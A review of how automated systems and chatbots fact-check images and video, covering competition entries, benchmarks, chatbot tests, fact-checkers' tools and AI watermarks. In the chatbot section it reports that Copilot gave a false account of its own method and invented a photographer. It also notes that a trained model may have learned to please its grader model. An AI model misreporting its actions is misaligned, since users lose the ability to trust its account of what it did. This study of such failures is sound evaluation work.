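The winning system, VILLAIN, splits the work into steps and gives each one to Gemini with different instructions. It first cuts the pages into passages and uses numerical representations of the text to compare their meaning with the claim. A second model reranks the hundred best passages and keeps ten, separately for pages from text search and from reverse image search. The system also retrieves a few images. Gemini then writes one report on the claim's text, one on its images and one on how everything fits together. From these reports it writes twenty questions and answers in four rounds, picks the ten most relevant, and gives a verdict.

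The baseline ranked pages only by how many words they shared with the query, giving rare words more weight. That method easily misses a page that describes the same event in different words. Two teams also tested retrieval models that compare text and images directly, and both reported gains.

Jung and colleagues tested some of their design choices on the development claims. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the three reports raised the score from 0.516 to 0.554, and re-reading pages that the organisers' software had missed raised it from 0.538 to 0.554. Replacing Flash with Gemini 2.5 Pro had a larger effect, raising the score to 0.634. Some of the progress since 2025 is therefore probably due to better language models, which any later entrant could also use.

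These systems cost little to run. VILLAIN makes eight calls to a language model per claim, while Ullrich and Drchal describe a system that makes one, at an average cost of $0.013. Each reverse image search added $0.003, and a commercial service for reading the resulting pages could add up to about $0.05 per image. Even that is far less than the cost of a day of a fact-checker's time, although the systems are also much less reliable than fact-checkers.

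Cao and colleagues conclude that using several reverse image search engines is crucial, because one engine may find pages that another misses. This makes sense, but the competition didn't really test it. They cite the AIC CTU team's use of Google Lens alongside the engine behind the organisers' collection. But Ullrich and Drchal report that the team left out the organisers' image-related pages because these had no source addresses, so the system relied on Google Lens alone for images. The team also did not test the system without image search. Both teams that finished higher used the organisers' image search results.

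The systems also did poorly on the roughly 21 test claims whose verdict is "not enough evidence". HUMANE scored zero on them, and the weak baseline did best, with 0.19. A tool that almost always reaches a firm conclusion could be more harmful than the overall scores suggest, because users can't tell which conclusions rest on too little evidence.

### Written evidence and human judges

HUMANE won with purely written evidence, which exposed a weakness in the scoring. Teams from the competition rated samples of evidence from five systems, with two ratings per sample. They were instructed to mark evidence down if it left out an image from the reference evidence, but they often judged the text sufficient without it.

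Across all five systems, the automatic evidence score had a correlation of only 0.31 with the human ratings of coverage (1 would mean perfect agreement on the ranking, and 0 none). The correlation between two human raters was 0.50. The automatic score's correlation with the human ratings was 0.06 for HUMANE's evidence and 0.58 for REVEAL's.

The people who judged the evidence were competitors, and there were only 25 samples per team, so the figures for single teams are rough. But Ullrich and Drchal report a more direct sign that the scoring is sensitive to presentation. On the development claims, the system scored 0.31 when it submitted only the answers from its question-and-answer pairs. With the same findings, it scored 0.39 when it submitted each question with its answer and attached the matching image where there was one.

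This may also explain why human judges rated AIC CTU's evidence almost as highly as HUMANE's, while the automatic method gave it a far lower score for coverage. The human ratings support the broad division between the top three teams and the others, but not the large gap between second and third place.

### How much image search adds

If written evidence is often enough for the verdict, images may matter mainly for finding that evidence. Papadopoulos and colleagues give the example of a post claiming that a photograph shows a Muslim congresswoman training at an Al Qaeda camp. The claim is false because the photograph dates from 1978 and the congresswoman was born in 1982. Both pieces of evidence are text, but a system needs the picture to find the photograph's date.

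Even so, text searches supplied 79.4% of the relevant excerpts in their data, and reverse image searches supplied 20.6%. A model picked out these excerpts from pages found by searching with both the text and the image of each post. For 919 of the posts, or 16%, neither search produced anything relevant. The dataset excludes manipulated and AI-generated images, so reverse image search should have had a good chance to help.

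A count of excerpts can understate the importance of image search, because one page that gives a photograph's origin may settle a claim when ten pages of background do not. Measuring a system's accuracy with one tool removed is more informative. AgentFact's accuracy on *RW-Post* fell from 57.0% to 53.4% without its image search and analysis component, and to 37.3% without text search.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EviScene*, found that image retrieval and web search contributed more equally. Their system gave a correct verdict with sufficient evidence for 52.3% of test images. That share fell to 40.0% without image retrieval, which includes reverse image search, and to 35.9% without web search.

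Their test depends more on image search because the system receives a picture with no accompanying claim. The posts in the other two datasets contain words, which often include a name or place to search for. In all of these systems, a model could also look at the picture before writing the text queries, so removing reverse image search does not remove the image's influence on the search. The drop of 3.6 points for AgentFact therefore probably understates what the image contributes.

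### The same claims with and without evidence

AVerImaTeC combines verdict and evidence in one score, so it can't show how often searching changes the verdict. *RW-Post* is better for this because it reports plain accuracy under three conditions. Its 1,268 test posts come from Snopes articles. In the closed-book condition, a model sees only the post. In the evidence-bounded condition, it also receives the evidence from the Snopes article. In the open-web condition, the system has to search the web and can't access fact-checking sites or anything published on or after the date of the fact check.

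| System, all using GPT-4o-mini | Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model given text only | Closed-book | 30.6% |
| Model given text and image | Closed-book | 34.5% |
| AgentFact | Open web | 57.8% |
| Model given text and evidence | Evidence-bounded | 84.5% |
| Model given text, image and evidence | Evidence-bounded | 83.8% |

AgentFact's score is about halfway between the no-evidence score and the evidence-bounded score, for which the model receives the fact-checkers' own evidence. Some of its gain over the no-evidence score could come from planning and extra rounds of reasoning, not only from search. The evidence-bounded score is a generous upper limit because the model receives exactly the items a professional chose to settle the claim.

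The closed-book accuracy is very low, mainly because GPT-4o-mini recognised only 7.5% of the false claims from their text. The published results for each verdict imply that about 64% of the test claims are false, so always answering "false" would be more accurate than AgentFact, which scored 57.8%. AgentFact does much better on macro-F1, which gives each verdict equal weight. It scores 48.7%, compared with roughly 26% for always answering "false".

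Adding the image helped GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, a little when it had no evidence and not at all when it did. This fits the idea that an image adds little once somebody has found out where it came from. It could also mean that the model was poor at combining pictures with text. Two open models did worse with both the image and the evidence than with the evidence alone, which suggests that the extra input sometimes caused errors.

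Images were more useful in *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which has about 6,000 claims, 42% of them with an image, and lets models answer "unknown". In tests without web search on the claims with images, adding the picture raised macro-F1 from 52% to 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 51% to 57% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini's share of "unknown" answers also fell from 40% to 16%. Fewer "unknown" answers are not always an improvement, though. In one case, Gemini accepted a manipulated picture as proof of a rare purple lobster, while Claude detected signs of editing.

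Web search seemed to help even more. It raised GPT-4o's overall score from 64.5% to 83.8%, and that of Moonshot-V1, a Chinese model, from 63.5% to 87.0%. But to save money, Yang and colleagues retested each model only on the claims it had first got wrong, so search could correct mistakes but could not introduce any.

Let *a* be the accuracy without search, *c* the share of errors that search corrects, and *h* the share of correct answers that it would spoil. The accuracy with search is

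*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

and the test in effect sets *h* to 0. If *a* is 0.65 and *c* is 0.55, that gives about 84%. If misleading pages spoiled one correct answer in ten, the true figure would be about 78%. Search would still be worthwhile, but by less than the published gain. Yang and colleagues also don't mention blocking fact-checking sites in this test, so the models may sometimes have found the published verdict.

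### Old claims and memory

A model may also answer correctly because the fact check was in its training data. On *RealFactBench*, GPT-4o without search scored 70% on claims from before 2024 and 49% on claims from after its training data ended. Rothermel and colleagues also found that scores dropped for claims from after the training cutoff, and they plan to add new claims to their benchmark every quarter until at least the end of 2028.

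Scores in the AVerImaTeC competition show no such drop. HUMANE scored 0.53 on the 330 test claims from before January 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ended, and 0.73 on the 22 later ones. Because there are so few later claims, the second figure has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.87. Most of the other teams also did better on the later claims. Cao and colleagues think evidence about recent events is easier to find, which is consistent with the AIC CTU team's empty results for older images.

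These results are consistent with each other. A model without search relies on what it learned in training, which covers recent events less well. Search makes the model depend more on what is still online, and pages about older events have had more time to disappear.

### Models released in 2026

The competition's leading systems used models from 2025. The experiments with EviScene, published in October 2026, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 from April and Gemini 3.7 Flash from August. Wang and colleagues gave each model a picture and asked whether the situation it showed had factual support. In one condition, the model answered from the picture alone. In the other, it could take up to 24 actions, such as searching the web, running a reverse image search or reading a page, but fact-checking sites were blocked.

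The test set has 377 supported and 1,150 refuted images. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers in each group, so a system that gives every image the same label scores 50%.

| | Balanced accuracy | Correct verdict with sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, picture alone | 75.9% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.5, with search | 78.1% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, picture alone | 75.6% | 9.1% |
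| Gemini 3.7 Flash, with search | 81.6% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, picture alone | 62.6% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with search | 62.4% | 32.7% |
| Specially trained Qwen3.5 9B, with search | 79.1% | 52.3% |

With search, about two in three of GPT-5.5's correct verdicts came with sufficient evidence, compared with only about one in twenty when it had the picture alone. Search made little difference to how often its verdicts were correct, so a benchmark that scored only verdicts would have missed most of this improvement.

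The trained Qwen model has only nine billion parameters, but it had the best evidence results of any system in the study. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was under two points. Gemini 3.7 Flash both graded the answers and helped select Qwen's training examples, so Qwen may have learned partly to produce answers that Gemini scores highly.

This task also differs from checking posts. Many of the images are synthetic pictures made for the benchmark, such as an altered version of a documented event. And because the system gets no caption, the test doesn't cover real photographs with false captions, a common type of image misinformation. Without the words about 9/11, the Lahore photograph shows a real fire, and "supported" would be the right answer. The results show that recent models can gather evidence about a picture, but their scores can't be compared directly with the competition's 0.5455.

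For posts with captions, Papadopoulos and colleagues report that a small model trained on their X data consistently beat commercial models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The small model may have done better partly because it was both trained and tested on labels that depend on what Community Notes writers considered misleading.

### Video

Tests of web search for video are much rarer. *HyperClaim* (July 2026) reported accuracy of 82% to 87% on three collections of true and false videos, but its system classifies each video without searching the web. In one comparison, accuracy was 70.4% from text alone, 73.2% with a transcript of the speech added, and 80.5% with the text and the video, so the moving images contain useful information for that model. As with the closed image benchmarks, the test can't show whether the model has learned to check facts or to recognise the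 style of misleading videos.

VeriTaS, a benchmark by Rothermel and colleagues, offers the most promising basis for a proper test. It has 25,000 claims in 54 languages and includes both images and videos from real posts, whereas many earlier collections with both media rely on invented claims. It also balances acceptable and misleading claims, so a system that always gives the same answer scores poorly.

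Fact-checkers rarely write about claims that turn out to be entirely acceptable, which account for only about 0.3% of the articles in the source data. The researchers therefore had language models write corrected versions of misleading claims and kept the original media. For the Edgware Road video, a corrected claim might give the real date in July. This makes the benchmark fairer but less natural, and a system could do well partly by recognising machine-written corrections. The researchers tried to prevent this by removing the 23% of corrected claims that did not seem like something a person would share.

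## How tools in use handle images and video

People who doubt a picture online are more likely to ask a chatbot than to use a research system. Michigan Public (2025) reports that disinformation researchers at DFRLab analysed more than 100,000 posts in which X users asked Grok about the first three days of the Israel-Iran war. Professional fact-checkers mostly use other software. Tests of chatbots and this software are smaller and less controlled than the benchmarks, but they cover products that people use.

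### Asking a chatbot where a photograph came from

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven AI models ten pictures by professional news photographers and asked whether each picture was real, who took it, where and when. A fact-checker could have answered these questions fairly quickly with a reverse image search, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), which describes the test.

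Across 280 queries, only 14 answers (5%) gave the correct place, date and photographer. GPT-5, the newest ChatGPT model at the time, did best, answering slightly more than a quarter of its queries correctly. If each model received the same number of queries, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 correct answers and the other six models gave about three combined.

This standard is stricter than many fact checks require. The place or the date alone would refute the Lahore post. The models identified places more often than dates, and dates more often than photographers, so they would have scored higher if the test had required only the place.

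One of the photographs shows people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain. Alberto Saiz took it for the Associated Press on 30 October 2024. Grok's Deep Research mode picked up clues such as a car's licence plate and the style of the buildings, but it gave too much weight to a shirt with "Venice Beach" on it and concluded that the floods were in Venice, Italy. Google's reverse image search found news articles with the same photograph, many of them crediting Saiz. Perplexity identified the photograph correctly from similar clues, but got none of the other nine fully right.

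The way the models search helps explain the mistake. Most of the chatbots seemed to describe the picture in words and then search the web for those words, whereas a reverse image search matches the picture itself. A photo of a kitchen in a Moroccan house damaged in the 2023 earthquake was described as a "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen". An older ChatGPT model, o4-mini-high, attributed the photo to the early weeks of the war in Ukraine, where shelling had left kitchens that fit the same description.

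A chatbot can therefore accept images and still search mostly with text. This loses visual information, just as restating an image claim in words for a text-only benchmark does. GPT-5 sometimes returned links to pages with the exact photograph, which suggests that it occasionally ran a reverse image search. That may partly explain its lead.

A chatbot's description of its own method is poor evidence of what it did. Microsoft's Copilot reported that it had read the camera data in a screenshot, which had none, and searched three image search engines. It then credited a photograph of the Myanmar earthquake to "John Smith" in Moscow.

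### Asking whether an image or video is real

All ten photographs were authentic, but every model labelled at least one of them AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza as fake because its search had found no copy from a news organisation.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether three chatbots could recognize AI-generated videos (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026, *AI Fools Itself*). Its analysts made 20 videos of false claims with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and removed the visible Sora logo with a free tool. They then asked each chatbot two questions about each video: "is this real" and "is this AI-generated".

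| | Failures without the logo, out of 40 | Failure rate with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 37 | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 31 | 0% |

The failures include refusals to answer. The chatbots evidently relied heavily on the logo. Grok once mistook it for the name of a broadcaster, "Sora News".

The Tow Center tested chatbots only on real photographs, and NewsGuard only on AI-generated videos, so a program that always gave the same answer could have judged authenticity perfectly in either test. Each test alone therefore gives little evidence of whether a chatbot can tell real from fake. Together they show that chatbots mistake real items for fake and fake items for real, but the results can't be combined into one error rate because the media and model versions differed. A better test would mix real and fake items of the same kind.

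In a trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact tested AI models on a mixture of claims, including some about images and video. Shortly before publishing a fact check, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about the claim. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, 33 of them before publication. Images or video were involved in 27 of those 33 errors. In 14 of the 27, at least one model accepted an AI-generated or edited item as real. In ten others, a model matched real footage or a real photograph to the wrong event. For example, Grok claimed that a picture of a traffic jam in Armenia showed people trying to leave Crimea, while Gemini 2.5 Pro placed it at the Burning Man festival in Nevada.

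Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so these figures can't be turned into an error rate. They also can't show that images are harder than text for chatbots, because many of the claims Full Fact checks involve images.

The reporters repeated their questions after publication, and some models then gave the right answer and cited Full Fact's article. This helps the person asking, but it doesn't show that the models could check the claims themselves. Google said that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. By then the fact checks were online, so the retest doesn't show how the website would have answered before they were published. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to posts instead of the image files. The objection is reasonable because a model that can't open a link can't examine the picture.

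Chatbots can also disagree about the same picture. In September 2026, Grok repeatedly called an altered photograph from a White House state dinner authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it and Copilot cited insufficient evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). This case shows that such errors can happen but not how often, since journalists are more likely to report a striking failure than a correct answer.

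Chatbots did better in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which used 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. NewsGuard had already documented these narratives, so the chatbots may have had published corrections to find, whereas Full Fact asked its first round of questions before publishing its own corrections. The better results therefore don't necessarily show that chatbots handle written claims better than pictures.

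### How quickly the results age

Newer models aren't better at every task. Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, asked 20 models to locate 25 travel photos and compared their results with those of Google Lens. Only a few ChatGPT models beat Lens, and not by much, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025). GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that GPT-5 did worse than the older o4-mini-high when Bellingcat tested it later, but the Tow Center had found the reverse.

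Both results could well be right. The Tow Center's photographs had appeared in the press, so a model could find copies of them. A travel photo may have no copy online, so the model has to work from the signs, plants and buildings in it. Chatbots can help with such pictures because reverse image search can't find a match.

Companies also add functions that make earlier results obsolete. In November 2025, RNZ (2025) carried an AFP report that Gemini had called a picture of a protest genuine even though Google's own AI had made it. In a NewsGuard test published in January 2026, Gemini recognised Google's AI images in five out of five attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 48% to 100%. That same month, The Intercept asked Gemini about a doctored photograph that the White House had posted. Gemini first reported that it contained a Google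 AI watermark, but in a later test reported that Google's AI had not made it.

Each of these scores applies only to one model on one date, and perhaps only to one way of accessing it. Google complained that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel. One of the three models was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by August 2026 Google had released Gemini 3.7 Flash. The reasons for a failure may still apply to newer models. Any model that searches with a description of a picture instead of the picture itself can confuse two similar scenes, however good the description is.

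### What fact-checkers use and what they lack

The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries, of which 53.3% had built AI tools into their work. The most common uses were research (77.4%) and translation (55.5%). Nearly half called deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge. Obstacles to using AI included high costs (named by 48.9%), a shortage of reliable tools (44.5%) and poor support for languages other than English (36.5%). The survey's categories are too broad to show how many organisations use reverse image search or transcription.

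In interviews for *From Trust to Truth* (2025), German and Ukrainian fact-checkers mentioned automatic subtitles, interview transcription and InVID, a browser extension for examining images and video. Some were looking for software that could pinpoint where a picture was taken, because existing tools could identify a city but struggled with the exact spot. No interviewee listed any of the older tools from partnerships with researchers among those they used. Better benchmark scores may therefore take a long time to help fact-checkers, if they help at all.

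InVID is now part of a larger plugin with more than 140,000 users. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes the plugin's newer assistant, which extracts the text, images and videos from a web page and suggests ways to check them. In a survey of 72 people at the 2025 GlobalFact conference, the main annual meeting of fact-checkers, about 61% reported using the tool often or very often. The developers ran the survey, and people who already liked the tool may have been more willing to answer.

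The main tools work on different parts of a post:

| Tool | What the software uses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse image search | The picture | The claim made about it |
| Keyframe search | Still frames from a video | Sound and movement |
| Transcription | Speech, turned into text | What the video shows and whether it is genuine |
| Character recognition | Words on an image, turned into text | The rest of the image |
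| Text matching with old fact checks | The words of the post | Its images and video |
| Image matching with old fact checks | The picture | The new caption |

Transcription suits speeches and interviews, where the false claim is usually in the words. Full Fact's software transcribes audio and video to find claims worth checking, according to IJNet's *5 AI-powered fact-checking tools for journalists*. The Brazilian fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos has offered its transcription tool free for a year to members of the International Fact-Checking Network. But a transcript of the Edgware Road clip would contain little to show that the clip was filmed in July. To show that, a fact-checker needs frames from the video and an earlier copy to compare them with.

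Matching saves the fact-checker from starting again when an old falsehood returns. One of the plugin's text searches uses only the first 100 characters of a post, to imitate a headline and avoid weak matches. The whole caption of the Lahore post, "we remember 911", fits within this limit, but it would match sincere tributes as readily as it would match the fact check. A second service compares more of the text, which wouldn't help here because the caption is so short.

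The plugin also compares images with a database of known fakes, which could catch the Lahore photograph if it is included. Somebody would still have to read the caption, since the new post might be a correction. Image matching can't find falsehoods that nobody has checked, which is a large gap in the Indian WhatsApp groups.

Sometimes the software can't extract anything from a page. In 2025, 30.82% of user requests to the assistant ended in errors at this step. Faulty addresses may have caused some of these errors, but Milner and colleagues also describe restricted access to social media sites as a major engineering problem.

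At GlobalFact 2026, held in Vilnius in June, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) presented a shared database of fact checks and a system that looks for emerging false narratives in more than 30 languages. According to EFCSN's *In Vilnius, fact-checkers double down on collaboration at GlobalFact 2026* (2026), AI will annotate each new article in the database and send uncertain cases back to the fact-checker. A larger shared database should make matching more useful, especially across languages. Whether it also helps with reused pictures depends on whether it stores the images as well as the written claims.

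### A watermark in two false portraits

Some AI companies now mark the images their software produces. In May 2026, OpenAI began adding SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to its images and opened a public tool that detects it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that its images also carry Content Credentials, signed information about a file's origin that follows the C2PA standard. This information is stored with the file, so it can disappear when somebody takes a screenshot or uploads the image. SynthID is in the pixels, so it is more likely to survive.

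The difference mattered in a June fact check of an X post that showed portraits of Barron Trump and Justin Trudeau side by side and asked whether they looked alike. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Photos Of Barron Trump, Justin Trudeau Present False Comparison*, first searched for the Trump portrait with Google Lens and found a similar Getty photograph from a fight night at the White House three days before the post. In the original, Barron Trump's parents are in the foreground. In the version on X, they had been removed, the crowd simplified and his skin tone made warmer.

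Thompson then uploaded both portraits to OpenAI's tool, which found no Content Credentials but detected an OpenAI SynthID watermark in each, showing that both had come from OpenAI's software. The image search had revealed the source of one portrait and how it had changed. Without the watermark, the Trudeau portrait would have been much harder to assess, because the fact check identifies no original for it.

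In September, Lead Stories checked another pair of portraits and found that only one was fake. It traced the picture of Melania Trump to a genuine Reuters photograph and detected an OpenAI watermark in the picture of Jenner (*FAKE Caitlyn Jenner Image Used In Melania Trump Comparison*, 2026). A fact-checker therefore has to examine each part of a composite separately.

### What a watermark leaves open

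A watermark shows that a company's software processed an image, but the image may still be mostly a real photograph. On 28 November 2026, the US congressman Ro Khanna posted a picture of himself watching football with his father. OpenAI's tool found a SynthID watermark in it. Khanna said he had used AI to blur some family photos, and posted another version with those photos blocked out. The tool found no watermark in the second version, and a separate detector rated it unlikely to be AI-generated. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) concluded that the blurring had caused the watermark. Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* reports a similar warning from Google that the watermark in its own images can't show whether AI created a picture or only modified it.

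The absence of a watermark shows less. OpenAI's tool doesn't detect images from other companies' generators, and OpenAI lists compression, cropping and editing among the things that can damage its own watermark. Let *p* be the chance that an image is AI-generated before anybody tests it, and *w* the share of AI images in which the tool would find a mark. If the tool never finds a mark in an ordinary photograph, the chance that an unmarked image is AI-generated is

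*p*(1 − *w*) / [*p*(1 − *w*) + 1 − *p*]

Suppose *p*, the chance that an image is AI-generated before the check, is 25%, close to the recent share of AI-generated items in fact-checkers' work. A negative result lowers that chance only to about 19% if the tool can find marks in 30% of AI images, but to about 3% if it can find them in 90%. The value of a negative result therefore depends mostly on how many AI companies use marks that the tool can read. OpenAI lists images, audio files and PDFs as supported types on the tool's current page, but not video.

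A watermark check, like a pixel detector, can't detect a false caption on a real photograph, such as the one from Lahore. Finding a watermark also doesn't show that a statement is false, because an AI-generated illustration can accompany a true one.

Content Credentials could do more to expose false captions, because camera makers and news organisations are adopting the same standard and the credentials can include a file's creation date. If a photograph still carried a trustworthy date from 2013, a reader could see that it did not show an event in 2001. But older photographs generally lack these credentials, and many newer ones lose them when shared.
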